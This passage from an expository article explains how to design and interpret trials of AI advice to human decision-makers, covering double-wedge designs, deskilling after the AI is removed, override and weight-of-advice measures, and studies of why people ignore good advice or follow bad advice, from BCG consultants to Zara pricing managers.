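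Splitting people into more groups makes each comparison less precise. The smallest double wedge has two periods and four groups. Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that minimize the worst-case total error across the four effects. For 100 clinicians and two periods, their formula assigns about 31 to never having advice, 25 to always having it, 25 to starting in the second period and 18 to stopping then. The group that never has advice is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it.

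In the second period, the estimate of the global effect uses only 56 of the 100 clinicians. Its margin of error is about a third wider than in an ordinary trial with 50 clinicians in each arm, and the margin on the skilling effect is nearly 50% wider. Adding periods leaves fewer people in each group. A trial with 12 monthly steps has 24 groups, so Penda's 103 clinicians would have provided about four per group.

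Precision can matter more than bias. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who come to agree with an AI more often as they use it, and compared the double wedge with randomizing cases. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and people who always have its advice eventually agree with it 20 percentage points more often than at first, whether it is right or wrong. An extra agreement is right 80% of the time, and the disagreement it replaces would have been right 20% of the time, so habituation adds 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 points of accuracy. In a trial that randomizes cases, people who have advice on half their cases acquire half the habit, so the trial misses about 6 of those points.

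Even so, in the simulations with a habit of that strength, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately only with at least 175 decision-makers. It needed about 830 for a habit half as strong and about 3,700 for one a quarter as strong. With fewer people, its larger random error outweighed the bias it removed. It needed fewer decision-makers when the simulated people gradually learned when to trust the AI, but thousands when they became tired of wrong alerts.

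A small organization that only wants to know the global effect should therefore usually give the adviser to half its staff throughout the trial. This avoids the bias from switching between cases and uses no data to estimate the other three effects. The double wedge is worthwhile when there are many decision-makers and a pilot suggests that their behavior changes. The design assumes that the AI stays the same throughout and that people do not influence one another. Language models that adapt to their users violate the first assumption.

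Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In all of them, at least some people used the AI more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access. Of the 274 trials, 189 randomized decision-makers, 52 randomized individual decisions and 11 randomized clusters of decision-makers. Another 21 compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's, without randomizing, and one did not specify its method.

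The count of 51 is approximate. An AI research tool called Elicit searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data, and one researcher then checked the extracted data, correcting the entry on repeated use for 36 trials. But the review leaves little doubt that the evidence is thin, especially since only 68 of the 274 trials took place in real working conditions.

The median trial had 89 decision-makers who made 28 decisions each, and a busy clinician can see 28 patients in a day or two. A trial that short comes closer to measuring the immediate effect of AI advice than its effect in routine use. How long a trial needs to run depends on how quickly behavior settles, which researchers can check by plotting the difference between arms against the number of cases people have handled. If the difference is still changing when the trial ends, the trial's average effect will not match the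 effect in later years.

### Testing people after the AI is gone

The skilling effect matters to any organization whose AI might fail, become too expensive or be unable to handle a case. The effect may be positive, since people can learn from advice. If it is negative, the people who are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes gradually lose skill.

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports one of the largest workplace trials to test this. The researchers gave data-science tasks to 573 consultants at the consulting firm BCG who did not normally do such work. One group had ChatGPT and brief training in using it. The other had training in Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer questions, and similar resources. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks.

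Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 points higher than those without it in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction, on a scale based on the average performance of BCG's data scientists. Afterward everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. That group was worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

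This is a failure to learn more, which is different from losing a skill. The consultants had little data-science skill to lose, and the control group had spent the same time practicing with other resources. The trial is good evidence that performance can improve greatly without any measurable gain in knowledge. But it covered only a few hours of work, so it can't show the effects of months of use.

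Newer experiments have also found losses after removing the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without an assistant that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of them, compared with 74% in the control group.

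Much of that 17-point gap may come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 26% of its members and the AI group 3%, so weaker participants remained mainly in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant. People who had lost the AI skipped significantly more problems in the first experiment but not in the second.

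Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference could reflect motivation, but a randomized trial found a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes this trial of about 1,000 high-school students, in which an ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores even more and caused no detectable drop in exam scores.

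Trials differ on whether people perform worse without AI after using it. Fan reports that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz, but that 211 people in another experiment scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without AI after having had access to it, and kept most of the gain a week later. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people used a language model and received feedback meant to help them decide what to delegate to it. On a later test without the model, they did about as well as people who had never had it.

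These experiments mostly involve people acquiring a skill. An organization with experienced staff also wants to know whether people lose skills they already have, and the best-known evidence on that is weaker. It comes from a 2025 study at four Polish centers, in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

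If AI caused that drop, it did serious harm, but the study was observational and had no group of doctors who never used AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

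The study also included only 19 doctors. Its interval is almost the same as that from a simple calculation that treats all 1,443 procedures as independent. If some doctors got much worse and others did not, the true uncertainty is larger.

A later Norwegian study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

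| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their earlier odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12), and inexperienced doctors' odds were 1.03 times their earlier odds (0.79 to 1.34). The model behind these estimates allowed for differences between doctors but not between patients. In the Polish study, the odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69 after adjustment for other factors.

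The Norwegian study did take the AI away, but it put everyone through the three phases in the same order, again without a control group. For the inexperienced doctors, the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart. They would normally have improved in that time, which could have masked a loss of skill from using AI. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase. The study makes a large loss of skill among experienced doctors less likely, but doesn't establish whether trainees lose skill.

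*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomized trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 6.9 percentage points. None of the trials later tested the doctors without AI, which could have shown whether using it had changed their unaided performance.

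Measuring performance with the AI cannot replace such a test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles while using AI systematically overstated how well they did afterward on their own. Accidental outages, such as those that have briefly cut customer-support agents off from their AI, provide a rough test, but an organization cannot choose when they happen or whom they affect.

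Doctors who lose a useful AI adviser may also miss adenomas it would have pointed out. Researchers can reduce that risk by testing unaided skill on recorded procedures with known findings, provided they give the same test to a randomly chosen group that never had the AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests a further randomization, in which some staff get extra training to replace the practice they lose by using the tool. If their unaided performance stays steady while their colleagues' declines, the organization will know it can keep the adviser and pay for the training.

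## Finding out whether people ignore good advice, and why

Researchers have to measure both whether the AI's advice was right and how far people followed it. Otherwise, if the AI changed little, they can't tell whether its advice was poor or staff ignored good advice. The organization needs a better AI in the first case, but in the second it needs to know what stops staff from using the one it has.

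### Override rate, switch rate and weight of advice

The override rate, the share of cases in which people override the advice, is easy to calculate and can look alarming. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a consumer-electronics company whose experts were still overriding its inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year.

A high override rate alone does not show underreliance, because the overrides may be right. Suppose two buyers each override 40 of 100 recommendations. The first buyer is right in 35 of those cases and the second in 5, so only the second is rejecting mostly good advice. Staff with a low override rate may still be rejecting most of the advice that could have changed their decisions. This happens if they override 5% of recommendations but would have decided differently from the AI on their own in only 8% of cases.

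The switch rate is more useful in a trial because it starts from the person's own answer, but researchers have to calculate it separately for good and bad advice. In their review, Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only overall switching or agreement.

For decisions about quantities, such as how much to stock, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

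If a buyer forecasts sales of 100 before the AI advises 140, and then settles on 110, the weight is (110 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 0.25. The weight is 0 if the buyer ignored the advice and 1 if the buyer copied it. An average of 0.25 could mean that every buyer moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that a quarter of them copied it and the rest ignored it, so a trial should report the whole distribution of weights.

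The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial answer. If the AI had advised 101, the same move from 100 to 110 would give a weight of 10, and if it had advised 100, the weight would be undefined. But some values above 1 reflect a real response to the advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an event at 25%, hears 50% from the AI and moves to 75%, which is a weight of 2.

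Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the buyer and the AI are. Suppose the buyer's forecasts typically miss by 20 units and the AI's by 10, that neither runs consistently high or low, and that their errors are unrelated. The weight that minimizes the average squared error is then:

best weight = buyer's error variance ÷ (buyer's error variance + AI's error variance) = 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8

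If the buyer gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.8, the typical miss falls to about 9 units, while at 0.25 it is still about 15. If the buyer were more accurate than the AI, with a typical miss of 10 units against the AI's 20, the best weight would be 0.2, and a weight of 0.25 would be slightly too high.

### What changes when people answer first

The switch rate and the weight of advice both require an initial answer, so researchers usually ask for one before they show the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence and 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). In most workplaces, though, the advice is on the screen from the start.

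Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may change what they do. Someone who has written down an answer may want to defend it, which would lower the switch rate. But someone who has to commit to an answer may think harder and need the AI less. The effect could go either way, and a trial can measure it by randomizing whether people answer before or after they see the advice.

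Researchers can also measure reliance without first recording people's own answers, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, by comparing how often people match the AI's recommendations when they can and cannot see them. In an animal-identification task in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people matched hidden recommendations 50.7% of the time and visible ones 84.4% of the time. Assuming that nobody moved away from a recommendation after seeing it, about two-thirds of the answers that would otherwise have differed changed to match it (33.7 of 49.3 percentage points). The same calculation for the bail trial gives less than a fifth (5.6 of 30.1 points).

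This method leaves the work as it is, but it gives only a group average and can't identify which people changed their minds. To detect underreliance, researchers would also have to make the comparison separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

### Workers who did not want evaluators to see them follow the AI

People may ignore advice they believe to be good because they worry about how following it will look. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 US freelancers he hired through the online labor platform Upwork in July 2025. One later withdrew, leaving 449.

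Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. The worker chose a category and then saw the AI's choice. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first choice or switch. Almog truthfully told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10. A human-resources specialist would score the workers to help decide which 30% to invite back at double the pay.

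The trial had three arms, which differed only in what the specialist would know. In the private arm, the specialist would see each worker's final accuracy. In the public arm, the specialist would also see how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. In the third arm, the specialist would see all of this and be assured that all the workers had strong records on the platform. Workers knew what the specialist would see. The table combines the two arms in which reliance was visible.

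| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switches, as a share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| Overrides, as a share of all images | about 17% | about 21% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Random assignment rules out most of the usual explanations for the difference. Workers in every arm had the same images, AI, pay and information about the AI's accuracy, so distrust of the AI or faith in their own eyesight would lower the switch rate equally in all three arms. Almog also told all workers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same task again with the same AI. Rejecting good advice therefore lowered a worker's result on the only measure the specialist was supposed to use.

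Workers also did not become more selective about which advice to follow when their reliance was visible. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the small difference in initial accuracy was well within chance. Almog then cancelled 14% of the switches in the private arm's data at random. This reduced the average gain from advice from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers gained when their reliance was visible. The additional rejections therefore did about as much harm as random ones would have done.

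A simple model in the paper shows why workers become less accurate when they worry about how an evaluator sees them. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever the chance that the first answer is right falls below the AI's accuracy of 85%. If the worker expects the evaluator to penalize each extra point of reliance on the AI as much as a loss of λ points of accuracy, the threshold drops to 85 − 100λ percent. With λ at 0.1, a worker who is 80% sure keeps the first answer and gives up 5 points of expected accuracy on that image.

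Almog also estimated how heavily workers penalize reliance. He asked 93 returning workers from the two public arms to score 20 profiles, with a bonus that depended on how many correct answers a worker they had rated gave in the next job. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. If workers expected the specialist to penalize reliance this heavily, λ would be 0.36 and they would switch only when they were less than 49% sure. The penalty could be fair if heavy switchers did worse in the next job than others with the same accuracy, but there is no obvious reason to expect that, since they would be using the same AI again.

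The reassurance did not measurably help. The switch rate fell by 4.0 points in the public arm and 4.6 points in the arm with reassurance, and accuracy fell by 2.8 and 2.6 points, respectively. The difference between the two switch rates has a margin of error of about 3 points, so reassurance could still have recovered up to half of the lost switching. In questionnaires, workers often said that praise of their records had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using less AI.

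When Almog asked workers which quality their public feedback should mention, 12% in the private arm chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26% in the other two arms. He concludes that workers fear seeming unsure of themselves. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because he had also reminded the second group that heavy reliance might worry future employers.

The job lasted half an hour and the evaluator was a stranger, so the main effect could be larger or smaller among colleagues. Because the evaluator influenced who would get more work, the trial does not separate embarrassment from concern about pay. Even in the private arm, workers did about 6 points worse than they would have by copying the AI every time. When reliance was visible, the shortfall was 8.6 points, so concern about image explains roughly a third of it.

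The finding also affects how researchers should run other trials. If staff know that their managers can see how often they override the AI, measuring reliance may change it. Researchers can reduce this risk by withholding individual records from managers and telling staff that they are doing so.

### An algorithm that allocators could question

Many organizations hope that people will accept advice more readily if they can see how the AI arrived at it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this at a large fashion company. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store.

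For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales, which they could check for themselves. For the other half, the recommendations came from a hard-to-follow machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with promotions and holidays. When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and performed better with it, although the two models were about equally good. When they overruled the simple model, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less.

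The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, 10 of whom made these decisions. When the simple model recommended something surprising, allocators made up an explanation of how its inputs had produced the result, decided they had found the flaw, and overruled the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Allocators could not do the same with the opaque model, and they were reassured by knowing that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The researchers call this reassurance "social proofing".

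The experiment compared two models that differed in several ways at once, so it cannot show that opacity itself raised acceptance. Colleagues' involvement in building the opaque model may explain the whole increase. Allocators may also have had good reason to distrust a three-week average before a holiday that the average ignored, although the poor results of their overrides suggest that they overrode it too often. Changing one thing at a time would separate these explanations. For example, a trial could give all allocators the opaque model and tell only a random half of them that colleagues had helped to build it.

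Making an algorithm easier to understand does not always lower acceptance. In the experiments that Knowledge at Wharton describes, it had no significant effect on trust. The Tapestry result is better read as a warning that experienced staff may use whatever they can see of an algorithm to argue against its advice.

### Advice that made more work

Following advice can also be inconvenient. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) studied a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. His algorithm chose the products for each machine every week and used that week's sales to adjust its next choice. It raised revenue in simulations. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), it failed to raise revenue in the field experiment because workers, on average, did not follow it.

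The workers had an incentive to raise sales. But changing what a machine sells means going to it and replacing the drinks, and an earlier summary, HKUST (2022), reports that workers gave this extra work as their main reason for not following the advice. If that was the reason, they may not have thought the advice was wrong. The company lost money by this only if the extra sales would have more than paid for the extra labor, so a trial of such advice should record how long the advice takes to carry out.

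Kawaguchi also found that workers were somewhat more willing to follow the recommendations when the algorithm used their own predictions of how new products would sell as its starting point. The most successful workers had been more likely than others to ignore the algorithm, but they were more likely to follow it once it included their predictions.

Perhaps people follow advice more willingly when they have had a say in it. But an algorithm that starts from a worker's forecast also tends to recommend what the worker already wanted to do, so agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind. Two more trial arms could separate these explanations. In one, the company would ask for forecasts and tell workers that it would not use them. In the other, it would use forecasts it had already collected and not tell workers it was doing so.

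### Caseworkers and radiologists

An early trial with public officials had much the same result as Kawaguchi's. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, tested a system for Swiss employment offices that predicted how each unemployed person would fare after each available program, such as a training course. A random half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received the predictions but could still choose any program, and they largely ignored the predictions.

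The researchers concluded that caseworkers needed stronger incentives to use such a system. That may be right, but they did not vary incentives, so the trial shows only that caseworkers ignored the advice, not why. It also provides almost no evidence about whether the predictions were good, since advice that nobody follows cannot help or harm anyone.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a later experiment in another public employment agency, which ensured that counselors saw the advice by making it a required step. Between October 2019 and June 2020, counselors had to assess each newly registered person, look at an algorithm's risk rating, and then either keep that rating or replace it with their own. Some counselors also saw the six facts that had affected the rating most. The paper argues that such explanations can make people more confident in some options than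 in others, however accurate the algorithm is. Both groups saw the rating, so comparing them cannot show how counselors would have done without it.

The best-known experiment in radiology, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), had professional radiologists read past chest X-rays, and varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not do so consistently, even though they were good enough to help. The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, and treating the two as independent when both came partly from the same image.

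An example shows how hard the correct calculation is. Suppose 10% of such patients have a certain disease. From the X-ray, the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 60%. If the two assessments rest on separate evidence, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds for patients in general:

combined odds = (0.25 × 1.5) ÷ 0.111 = 3.4, or a probability of about 77%

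If the AI has already accounted for everything the radiologist noticed, the right estimate is the AI's 60%. A radiologist who averages the two estimates gets 40%, which is too low in both cases. If the hospital treats patients whose chance is above 50%, it won't treat this patient.

Later research has supported the idea that people misjudge what they know. In a more recent version of his paper, Almog (2026) cites a controlled experiment by Caplin and colleagues, in which the gains from AI advice depended heavily on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. He also cites Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, who found that people struggle to recognize how much their private information is worth. These mistakes do more harm as AI advisers improve, because the AI is more often right when the person is wrong.

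### Hiring and pricing against the recommendation

Some of the most widely cited evidence that people ignore good advice comes from companies' own records. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the test's recommendations more often ended up with hires who left sooner. The researchers infer that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. But nobody had randomized how much freedom managers had, and a manager who often overrules a test may also be worse at keeping staff.

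Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the fashion retailer Zara, which uses software to recommend prices in its clearance sales. A pilot in 2008 raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010 managers often ignored the recommendations. They had previously used a rule of thumb based on how quickly stock was selling. In countries where Zara owned its stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommended price for each additional week that the stock would last, and 6.8% more likely for each additional price they had to set. Managers of franchised stores seemed, if anything, to follow the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set.

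Zara then began showing managers the measure of revenue that the software was designed to maximize, but this had no significant effect. Later it added a reference point to help managers judge whether the number was good. Among franchises, the two changes together raised adherence by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. The estimate comes from comparing trends across stores, not from random assignment, so something else that affected franchises at the time could have contributed. Still, it suggests that some managers were pursuing the wrong goal and that a small change to the screen helped.

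### Which explanations researchers have randomized

The table compares six reasons people might reject good advice, with the evidence from the studies above and the car-parts trial described earlier.

| Explanation | Evidence | Did a trial randomize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information: the person knows something the AI does not | Car-parts merchants' overrides raised profit on new products; clinical history improved radiologists' diagnoses | Yes, by ignoring overrides at random and by varying who saw the history |
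| Overconfidence: people think they know better than they do | Allocators' accounts of why they overruled the simple model; managers' worse hires | No; the fashion trial varied the model, and confidence came up in interviews |
| Misread probabilities: people combine their evidence with the AI's incorrectly | Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight | Partly; the experiment varied the predictions, and the researchers inferred the mistakes from a statistical model |
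| Image: people fear how reliance will look | Upwork workers switched less when an evaluator could see it | Yes |
| Incentives: following the advice costs effort or brings no reward | Vending-machine workers complained of extra work; Swiss caseworkers ignored predictions | No |
| Loss of autonomy: people dislike having a machine decide | Vending-machine workers followed advice that used their forecasts | Partly; using the forecasts also changed the advice |

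Private information differs from the other reasons for ignoring advice because overrides based on it can be correct. An organization should therefore check whether the rejected advice was right before it tries to persuade people to follow it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite laboratory research on autonomy, in which Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are less averse to an algorithm when they can make small changes to its output.

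The biggest gap in the table is incentives, which would be easy to randomize. Both the Swiss researchers and Kawaguchi's workers blamed them when advice was ignored. The vending-machine company could have given some workers extra paid time to carry out the recommendations. If those workers had then followed many more recommendations, the company would have learned that it didn't need to persuade them the advice was good.

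Asking people how sure they are of their own answer before they see the advice helps to narrow down why they ignore it. Suppose staff have been told that an AI is right 85% of the time. If they keep answers they call 95% certain, and only 65% of those answers are right, overconfidence is the likely reason. If they keep answers they call 60% certain, they either doubt the 85% figure or have some reason other than accuracy for refusing to switch, such as protecting their image or avoiding effort. Asking about confidence can change behavior, just as asking for an initial answer can, so it is safer to ask only a random subset of staff and check that the others switch about as often.

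## Finding out whether people follow bad advice, and why

Researchers can count a case as overreliance only if they know that the AI was wrong and that the person would have been right without it. Live trials rarely meet either condition, because the right answer is often unknown and a useful AI is rarely wrong.

Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases, and staff alone would get half of those right. Then staff can overrely on it in only 25 of every 1,000 cases. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often staff accept the bad advice, researchers need about 96 such cases, so they would have to collect about 3,840 cases in all and determine the correct answer in each. Even in the Penda trial's review of 1,000 red warnings, reviewers judged only 82 to be less than mostly safe and appropriate.

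### Making the mistakes on purpose

Researchers can randomize the quality of the advice, so that some staff work with a more accurate AI than others. This shows how staff adjust their effort to the AI they have. Researchers can also plant known errors in staged cases, which shows what happens when a particular piece of advice is wrong.

A planted error needs a comparison. If 45% of physicians get a case wrong after reading bad advice, some of them would have got it wrong anyway. The harm is:

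harm from a planted error = accuracy without advice − accuracy with the wrong advice

In the best design, researchers prepare three versions of each case, with no advice, correct advice and wrong advice, and randomize which version each person sees. If 80% of physicians solve a case with no advice and 55% solve it with wrong advice, the wrong advice lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points. Without the correct-advice version, researchers could mistake people who reject all advice for people with good judgment.

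The planted errors should also resemble the AI's real ones in kind and frequency. People will catch crude errors easily, and if half the advice is wrong, they may soon stop trusting any of it. A session of an hour or two is too short to show whether attention fades over months of use (the habituation effect).

Researchers should plant errors only in old or invented cases. An organization can put an invented case in the ordinary queue, provided the software intercepts the decision before anyone acts on it and then notifies the employee that the case was invented. In live work, researchers can still randomize between two systems of different quality that the organization would be willing to use anyway, such as the current version and its replacement. They should not make a system worse for the sake of the trial. A trial that affects real people also needs independent ethical review, a second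 check on high-stakes decisions, and a rule for stopping early if one arm does clearly worse. Managers should not use the results to discipline employees for trusting a system their employer gave them.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua randomized the quality of AI advice. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability.

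He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answer in every case. No real applicant could lose a job through bad advice. The design involved some deception, because the job advertisement told recruiters that a large organization had received the applications.

One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate theirs was. The recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback. The table shows averages for those 32, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

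| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Decisions that followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, though they did not open significantly more sections of it.

The evidence is much weaker for Dell'Acqua's best-known claim, that people with the better AI made worse decisions. Recruiters with the better AI made 1 percentage point fewer correct decisions (p = 0.52), with a 95% interval from roughly 4 points fewer to 2 points more. On a 10-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, the difference was 0.2 points and close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). It is safer to conclude that recruiters with the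 worse AI made up for its accuracy being 10 percentage points lower by giving the task more attention.

For yes-or-no decisions, the averages also reveal how often recruiters followed mistakes:

share of cases in which people follow bad advice = (share following the AI − accuracy + AI's error rate) ÷ 2

With the 85% AI, this gives (74 − 74 + 15) ÷ 2, or about 7% of applications, so recruiters accepted about half of the AI's mistakes. They also rejected correct advice on about 18% of applications, which lowered their accuracy more than accepting the mistakes did. A recruiter who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 85%.

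By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% AI followed bad advice on about 1% of applications and rejected good advice on about 23%. If those rough figures are right, attentive recruiters caught nearly all the AI's mistakes but also rejected almost a third of its good advice.

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of attention with a model in which checking takes effort. Suppose a recruiter checks an application only when doing so raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI is 85% likely to be right, the recruiter checks and gets the answer right. If it is 92% likely to be right, the recruiter accepts its answer and is wrong 8% of the time, so the better AI leads to a worse decision. This result depends on assuming that a recruiter who checks is always right, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua notes that a better AI can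 still lead to worse decisions if checking is imperfect, but the conditions must then favor the worse AI much more.

In this trial, each application took 11 more seconds with the worse AI, and correct decisions did not reliably increase. The trial therefore does not show that an employer needs a worse AI.

### A credit score that made committees work harder

Advice does not always reduce effort. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, studied BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses without audited accounts. A loan officer visits the applicant's business, estimates its sales and costs, and takes the application to a committee that includes the branch manager. If the committee can't agree, it refers the application to a busy regional manager or sends the officer back for more information.

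The bank had a new statistical score that predicted default. Over four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three groups when the committee began discussing it. Committees saw no score for the first group and saw the score from the start for the second. For the third, they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, which they knew was coming.

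Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Scores lowered that share by 4.6 percentage points, with no significant difference between the two ways of providing them. Committees with scores also spent more time on difficult applications, such as those for larger loans.

In the third group, about three-quarters of the improvement came before the committee saw the score, and committees almost never changed their provisional decisions afterward. The score used only information the loan officer had already collected. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by giving members a reason to use what they knew, perhaps because a colleague could soon compare their judgment with it.

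However, the third group differed from the first in two ways. Its committees expected a score, and they had to record a decision they could revise. People may find it easier to agree on a provisional decision. A fourth group that made provisional decisions without expecting a score would have separated the two effects.

A committee that reaches a decision may still reach a bad one. Default rates on the loans did not differ significantly between the groups. Defaults did fall in the pilot branches relative to similar branches without the score, but the branches were not randomized. The trial included no deliberately wrong scores, so it can't show whether committees would have noticed one.

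The committees may have responded differently from the recruiters because they still had a decision to make after seeing the AI's advice. A recruiter could finish an application by copying the AI's answer, but a committee with a risk score still had to decide the size of the loan. Committees without scores changed the requested amount in 92% of approvals. BancaMia could test this explanation by giving some committees a recommended loan amount instead of a score. If they then spent less time and made worse decisions, the form of the advice would matter more than its accuracy.

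### Consultants and a case chosen to defeat GPT-4

The best-known example of people making errors by following a language model comes from a 2023 experiment at BCG, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). In it, 758 consultants did realistic work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of them developed a new shoe, a task that suited the model. Those with GPT-4 worked faster, and graders rated their answers about 30% higher.

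The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had adapted the case so that GPT-4 would get the answer wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it |
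|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Some of the consultants who had GPT-4 also got an overview, a set of videos and documents on using the model well. If GPT-4 helped nobody on this case, it misled about one in six of the consultants without the overview who would otherwise have been right, and about three in ten of those with it. The difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the overview protected anyone.

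Graders who did not know the right answer found the arguments of consultants with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive than those of consultants without it, even among consultants whose recommendation was wrong (last row of the table). A supervisor who reviews the finished memo would therefore have a harder time spotting the mistake.

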